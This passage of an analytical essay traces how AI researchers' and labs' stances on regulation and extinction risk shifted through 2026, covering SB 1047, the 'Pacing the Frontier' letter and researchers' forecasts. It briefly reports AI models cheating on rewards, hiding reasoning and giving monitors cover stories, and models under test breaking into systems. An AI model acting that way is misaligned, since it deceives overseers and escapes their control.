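- write, publish and follow a safety plan;
- keep the ability to shut down every copy of a model under their control;
- assess each model before release, and hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
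- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

It also protected whistleblowers. It required much more than disclosure but less than licensing, because no official would have approved a model in advance. The developer would have made that judgement itself, and the attorney general could have sued if the developer failed to take reasonable care and harm followed or was imminent.

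Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in August to support the bill, which they called the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. They argued that companies could test their most powerful models for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards.

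Other prominent researchers opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image collection helped start the deep-learning boom, warned that it would hold developers responsible for how others used their models and discourage them from sharing any. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications rather than the underlying technology. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill, as did a group of faculty and students at the University of California.

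Much of the argument was about open models, which anyone can download and alter. University researchers depend on large models that companies such as Meta give away, and they feared that a company liable for other people's misuse of its models would stop releasing them. Supporters replied that the bill would not apply to universities, since none spends $100 million on training a model. That was true, but it did not address this fear. The amended bill limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled, and made anyone who spent more than $10 million on modifying a model responsible for the result. Both changes narrowed the problem, but a developer could still have been liable for cheaper modifications.

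The two leading laboratories also disagreed. In July, Anthropic said it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe rather than enforce detailed rules beforehand. Legislators then dropped a planned new agency, removed criminal penalties for false statements to it, and restricted the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Amodei did not endorse the bill but wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this.

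OpenAI publicly opposed the bill the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that rules on frontier AI should come from the federal government. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that there was an actual bill. Kwon's letter does not quite contradict Altman's earlier statements, since OpenAI could support federal regulation while opposing a state bill. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so in practice OpenAI's position meant no binding rules for the time being.

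The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Most academic critics had objected for a different reason. Li and LeCun thought the bill would burden too many people, whereas Newsom's reasoning, taken literally, supported a broader law. The state's next attempt, SB 53 in 2025, kept the disclosure duties and whistleblower protection but left out the annual audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

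Signing the May 2023 extinction statement was a poor predictor of support for SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Hinton, Amodei and Altman all signed the statement, but by August 2024 Hinton was campaigning for the bill, Amodei was cautiously favourable, and Altman's company, OpenAI, was trying to stop it.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter of July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Information Age and other outlets mistook this for a plea to slow down. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) described the request as "very simple": to slow down AI development until people can be sure of controlling it. CNN's headline described employees as "calling for a slowdown".

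The request is mildly worded. The signatories ask the government to support an effort to produce governance tools for "automated AI development". The government would not have to lead the effort or pass a law, and no one would be committed to using the tools. "Automated AI development" covers only AI systems that do AI research, which leaves out most uses of AI. The signatories do not say who would decide when to use the tools, or on what evidence. "Governance tools" could mean a treaty, a licensing law or an agreement among companies.

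According to the text, the obstacle is that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that he had talked to many signatories and "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, attributes its reach to its drafting. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, he highlights three choices, which are separating preparing from acting, writing "pacing" rather than "pause" or "shutdown", and not spelling out the danger to human survival. He thinks the letter contains about as much as it could without losing signatories. Critics could call the same choices evasive, and the signatories' comments partly support that criticism. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI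 developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one OpenAI researcher wants the world to coordinate to slow the race, while a Google employee thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because planning is better than panic.

The list includes Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman). By 19 September, the website also listed Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. The number of signatories had reached 1,376 by 12 August and then rose by only ten in more than five weeks, even though OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that time. Most people who want to sign a widely reported letter do so in the first few days, so opinion may have changed even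 though the count barely did.

Only employees of frontier companies could sign in 2026, whereas anyone could sign the pause letter of March 2023. The best-known names on the pause letter were professors, entrepreneurs and authors, most of whom would have lost nothing from a halt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes co-founders and chief scientists taking up a cause that once belonged to sceptics and academics. That is right about slowing AI development, but several of those founders, including Amodei, Legg and Sutskever, had already expressed public concern about AI by signing the extinction statement in 2023. In 2026 they asked a government for a means of slowing AI down for the first time.

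The 1,134 employees who signed the 2026 letter had support from their employers. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, Axios reports, and *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) includes statements from both OpenAI and Anthropic welcoming the letter. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees signed a letter that criticised weak safety oversight in the industry and asked for more protection for whistleblowers, as Lebanon24 reported in *في رسالة مفتوحة... عاملون في أكبر شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذرون من مخاطرها*. The increase in signatures suggests less about growing concern than its size implies, because the later group was agreeing with its employers rather than accusing them. Each signature from the staff who backed SB 1047 is better evidence of conviction, because anyone still at OpenAI who signed was contradicting a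 letter the company had sent 19 days earlier.

Even with that encouragement, at least a quarter of the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, according to Deseret News. Some may have disliked publicity, and others may have doubted that their managers' approval would last.

The usual charge against such letters is regulatory capture. O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He may well be right, but if the tools turned out to be expensive inspections that only a few companies could afford, the effect on competition would be the same whatever the signatories intended.

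### The paper and the letter of autumn 2026

Two months later, a paper by some of the same people described what the tools might be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers the possibility that AI systems will compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

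Chan and colleagues' summary for GovAI, a research institute, is far more specific than the July letter. They recommend regulation, including placing auditors inside frontier companies and requiring those companies to report how much of their research they have automated. They also list options for limiting an intelligence explosion, including safety requirements that a developer must meet before continuing, a "speed limit" on how fast capabilities grow, and the power to shut down dangerous experiments.

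Pachocki and Clark had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but their names on the later paper do not show that their views hardened between July and September. The paper's summary introduces its stricter measures with "such as", and co-authors of a long paper need not favour every example. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the co-authors from companies signed in a personal capacity and accept that hardware limits and diminishing returns to research could prevent an intelligence explosion. Still, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a paper that recommends compulsory reporting, two years after his company opposed a bill that would have required some reporting.

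The 2026 texts are not fully independent, because the people behind them overlap. The computer scientist Dawn Song is also named on both the July letter and the September paper. Another of the paper's authors, Girish Sastry, works at Guidelight, which helped to organise the July letter. A third, the economist Anton Korinek, co-organised a separate letter of 13 July in which more than 200 economists and technology figures asked policymakers to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" for AI (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*). Clark signed that letter too, so his name is on all three documents.

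The letter of 13 October responded to that year's break-ins by AI models being tested. The signatories wanted organisations to start by "air-gapping" any model capable of cyberattacks (cutting it off from outside networks). They also wanted an international body to set standards for giving such models more access and to keep a record of failures. Companies would have to report breaches to this body, and the reports would eventually become public, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. These measures would not prevent anyone from training more capable models.

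News reports disagreed about the number of signatories. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported "more than 200", CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported about 400, and dpa-AFX reported 463 from 34 countries. The list was probably growing while journalists wrote, so comparing the signatory counts of two letters is of little use unless both were taken the same number of days after launch.

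### Researchers who would not sign

Despite LeCun's refusal in October 2026, he and the letter's signatories partly agree on what caused the break-ins. He has argued that they were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential threat, CNA reports. The signatories also blamed some incidents on an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them. They differ over the implications. If the cause is ordinary carelessness, companies might fix it themselves. The signatories think that voluntary commitments are not enough, and that future failures could do far more damage.

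He may not have changed his mind much since 2015, either. He signed a letter that asked for research and has refused to sign texts that asked for restrictions, which is consistent with a steady belief that safety needs research rather than restrictions. In 2025 he was still arguing that large language models were heading for a technological dead end, according to The Decoder's article on the superintelligence statement. On that view, today's laboratories are not close to building superintelligence, so he would have little reason to want a ban on it.

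Ng opposed the pause proposed in 2023 for a different reason, which would hold even if the risks were real. He thought that only governments could enforce a pause, and that letting them halt a technology they did not understand would damage competition and set a terrible precedent.

Other critics of the pause letter wanted more regulation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing to workers and the public. They asked for laws to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

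Opponents of restrictions have also written joint letters. On 24 July 2026, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Nvidia and other large technology companies signed a letter urging US policymakers not to ban open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The Next Web noted that staff at some of the laboratories that had just supported openness also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed the 24 July letter. Anthropic responded separately that it had never advocated a ban on open models. A person can oppose such a ban and support pacing without contradiction, although pacing is harder once a model is open.

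### What a list of names can measure

The number of signatures on a letter depends on at least four things:

signatures = N × s × a × w

The number of signatures on a letter is N × s × a × w, where N is the number of people entitled to sign, s is the share of them who see the text in time, a is the share of those who agree with it, and w is the share of those who agree who are willing to sign. If 10,000 people are eligible, half of them see the letter, 30% of those agree with it and 80% of those who agree will sign, it gets 1,200 names. It also gets 1,200 if 60% agree and only 40% of those will sign. Readers therefore can't tell from the total whether a minority of a company's staff agree and most of them are willing to sign, or a majority agree but most of them are afraid to.

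It is uncertain how many people could have signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Chan and colleagues write in their summary that only "thousands" of researchers work on frontier AI. If 5,000 people could have signed, the 1,386 signatories are 28% of them, which would be a remarkable share. If engineers, lawyers and policy staff were also eligible, and the total was 20,000, the signatories are 7%. Neither share would show that the staff who didn't sign disagreed.

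A vaguer letter can attract more signatures without changing anybody's mind. If 30% of a laboratory's staff wanted to slow down now and another 40% wanted only to prepare to, a letter demanding a slowdown could attract signatures from 30% of them, and a letter about preparation from 70%. If the first letter came out in 2023 and the second in 2026, support would appear to have more than doubled, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

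People who signed several letters are more useful evidence, because their positions can be compared over time, but their signatures do not always show a change of view. Zaremba signed the call for binding red lines in 2025 and the milder pacing letter in 2026, which suggests a settled view. Amodei signed only the second. He may have changed his mind, or he may always have been willing to accept tools but not binding limits. Persuasive evidence of change would be someone publicly refusing a proposal and later signing one at least as strict.

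New signatories show that a view has supporters where few had been visible before. Most of the 1,386 had no earlier public position, so their signatures show that many frontier employees supported preparation for pacing in 2026, but not that fewer would have done so in 2023. Hinton, for example, did not sign the pause letter in March 2023 but signed the extinction statement that May, after leaving Google. His signature alone can't show whether he had changed his mind or had only become freer to speak.

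OpenAI, as a company, comes closer than most individuals to a persuasive case of changed views. It opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, a request for tools to pace AI, in July 2026. But Kwon's letter opposing SB 1047 objected to a state acting in place of the federal government, and *Pacing the Frontier* is addressed to the federal government, so OpenAI could have supported it in 2024 without withdrawing that objection.

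## Researchers' own accounts of changing their minds

In May 2023, just after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, and that he no longer thought so. His account gives an earlier view, a later view and a rough date for the change, which a signature on a letter does not. His recollection matches what he told the New Yorker in 2015, when he said to expect such systems no sooner than 2070. Few researchers have left so complete a record, and several of the best-known warnings of 2026 came from people who had already been worried for years.

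### Hinton and Bengio since 2023

Hinton changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass human intelligence because language models had learned so much with so few connections. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections. The largest models had perhaps a hundredth as many, yet GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that the models' training method might be better than the brain's way of learning. Copies of a model can also be trained on different material and then combine what they learned by sharing the changes to their connections, while people have to teach one another slowly through language. His new estimate, made without much confidence, was 5 to 20 years.

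Geoffrey Hinton's policy demands were modest at first. He told CNN that he had not signed the pause letter because researchers in China would carry on if Americans stopped, so his job at Google was not his only reason for not signing. By December 2024 he was telling the BBC that only government regulation could make large companies do more safety research, since the profit motive would not. He signed the call for a ban on superintelligence in 2025 and the containment letter in October 2026. The ban would apply everywhere, so he could support it and still object to a pause by Americans alone.

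It is harder to tell whether Hinton's estimate of the danger has changed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk from an institute that campaigns on it, quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, putting the risk at "more than 50%". The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives his estimate as 10 to 20% within 30 years. Hinton has explained that the high figure is his own judgement, and that he lowers it to 10 to 20% to allow for colleagues who are less worried, so these figures don't necessarily show his alarm rising and then falling.

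Yoshua Bengio changed his mind at about the same time and for similar reasons. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he shortened his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. He had read the arguments about loss of control years earlier, and he came to suspect that he hadn't taken them seriously because he wanted to feel good about his own work. If he is right, other researchers who dismiss the danger may have the same bias, though people who have built a career on AI safety have an equivalent motive to believe in it.

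Bengio wanted binding rules from the start. He signed the pause letter, asked the US Senate for regulation in July 2023, and supported SB 1047 a year later. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI with no goals of its own. In January 2026 he told Fortune he had become much more optimistic about a technical solution, but that autumn he co-wrote the paper recommending audits and compulsory reporting and signed the containment letter. A technical solution protects nobody if developers are free to ignore it, so he could be more optimistic about the research and still want binding rules.

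### Paul Christiano's three years of forecasts

Paul Christiano helped invent the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He has worried about AI safety for years, and in 2016 he co-wrote an influential paper on it with Dario Amodei (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

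In April 2023 Christiano published a set of probabilities, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, of extinction by other routes at 9%, and of other bad outcomes, such as a permanent dystopia, at 15%. Together these gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That autumn, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI capable of building a structure around the sun to capture its energy.

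Paul Christiano's policy views depended on how near he thought the danger was. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he backed company policies that say in advance which dangerous abilities would require the developer to stop until it had better protections. He did not regard them as a substitute for law, and wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He thought the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause at once, but he judged the current risk low enough that companies could defensibly continue if they had a good plan for detecting and responding to increases in it. He also suggested that governments might limit how fast training compute grows, which is effectively a form of pacing, three years before staff at frontier AI companies signed a letter about pacing.

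By September 2026, Paul Christiano no longer considered the risk of a catastrophic loss of control acceptably low. "I now believe there is a meaningful risk" of this "in the very near term", he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He cited the recent growth in capabilities and the continuing difficulty of alignment. If AI research became fully automated, he expected that six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. He also thought that training by trial and error could reward AI agents for seeking power and hiding what they do, and after that year's incidents he no longer considered this only theoretical. He predicted that full automation would take from several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's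 Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*.

Two months later, Christiano went further in lectures that Hinton hosted in Toronto. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" by late 2029. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

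His 22% estimate from 2023 allowed for whatever precautions people would actually take, while the 50% assumes the most reckless path, so the two figures don't show that his estimate more than doubled. For the realistic path, he gave no number in the lecture, only the words "exceptionally high".

The change in his timelines is much clearer. On Patel's podcast in November he gave roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. His 2023 forecast of 15% by 2030 covered about six years, and if p is the chance in each year, then

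(1 − p)^6 = 0.85, so p ≈ 2.7%

One in three is about 12 times that. The comparison is rough because he described the two systems differently and assumed no slowdown for the newer figure, but neither difference is likely to explain a factor of 12.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano naming two recent developments that had changed his mind about the speed of AI progress. The first was how well AI systems now did on research problems in mathematics and computer science. The second was METR's report on Anthropic, published days before the interview. He also admitted that progress had already been faster than he forecast before these developments. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he argued in his second lecture that October's advances in mathematics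 had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power.

Mowshowitz, who shares most of Christiano's fears, thinks the METR report is a weak reason to change one's views much, because it matched what trend lines and laboratory staff had already indicated. How much a person should revise their views depends on how much they trusted the companies beforehand. An outside check, even a heavily redacted one, gave good reason to revise to people who had dismissed Anthropic's claims as marketing, but little to those who already believed them.

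Accounts differ on how strict a policy Christiano now favours. In his first lecture, he says that "we may need to slow down or stop development along the current trajectory". Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, says Christiano thinks we should probably slow down now. Mowshowitz, summarising the podcast, says Christiano thinks we should pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. In September Christiano had asked for slowing "when necessary", along with shared evidence, common standards and international coordination. All of these fit his 2023 position, though the danger is now much closer.

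### Old worries, newly public

In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), an essay that puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and calls for development to pause now. Irving had been chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He writes that he has spent almost a decade thinking about what could go wrong. In 2018, he and Christiano proposed a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, in which the systems debate each other so that a human judge can catch their errors. The essay is therefore better evidence that an already worried expert is speaking plainly than that he has changed his mind.

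His reasoning also differs from Christiano's. He says the 50% is imprecise and reflects several basic debates that he doesn't expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course. A faster model or a worse incident would make this argument more urgent, but it doesn't depend on either. Its weak point is that it needs people to be able to do useful research with weaker models during the pause. If they can only settle the debates by building the systems in question, stopping would postpone the answers along with the danger.

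Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew over 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

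Coxon hasn't given a dated earlier view, so nobody can measure how far his beliefs moved. He had joined Anthropic only four months before, which suggests he still found the work acceptable when he joined. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners later. Speaking out cost him his shares, because he left two months before any of them would have vested.

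The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised anyone could be so definite "after six weeks on the job" (Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Coxon says Bremmer got the length wrong, and the objection ignores Coxon's time at OpenAI. The objection still has some force, because a pretraining researcher can see how fast models improve but has no special knowledge of whether alignment research will keep up.

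Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their views for the press and express fear in private. Two colleagues then backed him publicly. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If staff held these views all along, some of the apparent shift in expert opinion during 2026 came from people speaking more openly.

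Hubinger did report one change. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was "happening faster than we thought" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*). His fear was at least seven years old, since he had co-written a paper in 2019 on how a trained system might acquire goals its makers never intended. He did not call for a law in his reply to Coxon.

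Some people were new to the subject. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, his discipline's highest honour, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematics for AI safety. He was very worried about extinction, but he also saw little future in the kind of research he enjoyed. Timothy Gowers, an earlier medallist, agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute without sharing his level of concern. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that climate change had been his "anxiety of choice" and that he joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He decided that the risk deserved his attention before he changed his estimate of it, a shift that a survey asking only for a probability would have missed.

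### What unnamed employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources described models that cheat to earn rewards and hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a cover story. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

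Although two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, it is very few for estimating opinion. The article gives no count of employees on either side, and some of its sources may not be employees. If 25 of 5,000 staff at the two companies had spoken, they would be 0.5% of the workforce. Thousands of colleagues may have shared the sources' concerns, or only a small group, and people who are satisfied with their employer's precautions seldom contact reporters.

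The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories began to shift in June, which he attributed to more persistent models and growing capabilities in internal tests. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that this was his personal experience. If he is right about the timing, the shift began before the Hugging Face break-in.

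The policy implications are not obvious, because a model that a company keeps to itself can still escape, be stolen or help build its successor. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Refusing to release models would also leave outsiders with less to inspect, which strengthens the case that several of Field's interviewees made in 2025 for compulsory reports on internal use. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

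### Experts who held their ground

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had much the same evidence but reached the opposite conclusion. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research was counterproductive and that leading companies wanted regulatory capture in the name of safety. In 2024 he argued that researchers should have the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before they worry about controlling machines smarter than people. He compared working on such control now to planning the safety of transatlantic jets in 1925.

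LeCun's scepticism has a technical basis. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, and he argued in 2023 that if each has a chance e of taking the answer off course, then

chance that an answer of n words is still right = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error in each word, is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer is right 37% of the time and a 5,000-word answer less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake, and critics objected that models can notice and correct their errors. METR's results since then favour the critics, because a horizon that grows from minutes to many hours is hard to reconcile with errors that always compound. LeCun could answer that today's agents, which run tools and check their own work, already differ from the systems he was criticising. His broader claim, that language models alone will not reach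 human-level intelligence, is still open.

Andrew Ng argues more from incentives. In 2015 he compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source software. On this view, licensing would protect those companies. The concern is serious, but it implies that they would support strict rules, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047.

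Gary Marcus shares much of their doubt about the technology but disagrees with both of them about the law. He does not expect AGI soon and was still disputing charts of AI progress in 2026. Yet in May 2023 he asked the US Senate for a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before companies release AI systems widely, and for an international agency. He argues that current systems are unreliable and that the firms selling them can't be trusted to police themselves.

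The most developed argument against restricting AI development is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal over decades. They argue that a sudden advance in the laboratory would not change the world as suddenly, because inventing better methods, building useful products and adopting those products can each only happen so fast. Hospitals, banks and power companies, for example, adopt new tools slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences and regulators oversee them.

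They therefore favour resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong instead of trying to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model. Examples include stronger computer security, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and regulators with more technical staff. A fraudster's request for an email is often indistinguishable from a marketer's, so they would put much of the defence in spam filters and bank checks instead of in the model. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few licensed firms because it would concentrate power and make those firms single points of failure. They argue that such restrictions, meant to guard against superintelligence, could make things worse if it never comes.

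Later in 2025, the AI Futures Project, whose members expect an intelligence explosion, published a reply titled *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that adoption is already fast, because doctors, lawyers and programmers started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. More importantly, it argues, AI that automates AI research needs to be adopted only by the company that built it, so slow adoption by hospitals would not delay that automation.

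Evidence from 2026 supports each side on a different point. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which fits the critics' argument about research inside a company. In Naam's analysis, the tasks that AI completes reliably in everyday work at OpenAI and Google are much shorter, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the rest of the economy.

The two camps narrowed their disagreement in November 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several members of the AI Futures Project. All of them agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years, but they still disagreed about whether that was likely. They also agreed that transparency and auditing were worthwhile and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor still did not support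 a pause, but someone who shared their views could back the kind of reporting law that many worried researchers want.

The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that the same trend will eventually pass human ability. He adds that Pinker has doubted further progress at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019. That record counts against Pinker's forecasts, but not against his point about experiments. The need to run them would slow an AI system developing a new drug or weapon, however intelligent it was.

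### The reasons people give

The table sorts the reasons that five of these people have given in public. It leaves out Irving, who argued from unresolved debates.

| | Surprising capabilities | Shorter timeline | Observed misbehaviour | Distrust of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | main reason in 2023 | yes | – | by 2024 |
| Bengio | main reason in 2023 | yes | by 2025 | by 2025 |
| Christiano | yes, especially mathematics | main change in 2026 | yes | says industry is not on track |
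| Coxon | yes | yes | yes | main reason |
| Hubinger | – | main change in 2026 | – | says Anthropic is trying its best |

Surprising capabilities and shorter timelines are largely the same reason, since people usually shorten their timelines because a system did something they hadn't expected so soon. Researchers began citing misbehaviour later, once there were AI agents that could actually misbehave. Distrust of the laboratories bears most directly on regulation. A researcher who thinks advanced AI is close but trusts the laboratories may be satisfied with voluntary commitments, while Marcus, who thinks it is far off and doesn't trust them, wants a regulator.

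### How far to trust these accounts

Newspapers are far more likely to report on researchers who become alarmed than on those who become less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys everyone on its panel, whether or not their answers are newsworthy, and found that the people who clearly raised their forecast of AI's impact only modestly outnumbered those who clearly lowered it. Someone who followed only the year's resignations and essays would not learn about the second group.

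Fear of the consequences distorts testimony in the other direction. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a collective walkout, lists reasons why worried staff might stay silent, including their income and reputation. Foreign employees on a common type of US work visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Under the proposal, researchers would confidentially pledge to stop capabilities work for some months if enough colleagues at every leading laboratory do the same. Even if nobody walked out, the published tallies of pledges would provide the numbers missing from the Axios report. A pledge to stop work is also stronger evidence than a complaint to a journalist.

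Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his forecast to a later date during 2025, but after METR's report he made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz thinks people revised their views too much that week, though partly because they had revised them too little before. He also expects critics to declare the forecasters discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully.

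A year without superintelligence would be weak evidence against researchers who think it could arrive soon. Suppose Christiano gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year, a sceptic gives it one in a hundred, and nobody slows AI development. Christiano then puts the chance of a year without superintelligence at 67% and the sceptic puts it at 99%, so such a year should shift the odds between them by a factor of only about 1.5 in the sceptic's favour. If superintelligence did arrive, the odds would shift by a factor of 33 in Christiano's favour.

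## What AI companies and their leaders have asked for and done

OpenAI and Anthropic both called for strict regulation in 2023, moved away from it in 2025, and called for it again in 2026. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Senate for compulsory safety tests in 2023. His company concentrated on disclosure laws in 2025, and Amodei asked for tests again in 2026.

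### OpenAI since 2023

Altman's 2023 proposal also called for independent audits and safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the open internet. Developers would have needed a licence only above a capability threshold, so small companies could have carried on without one.

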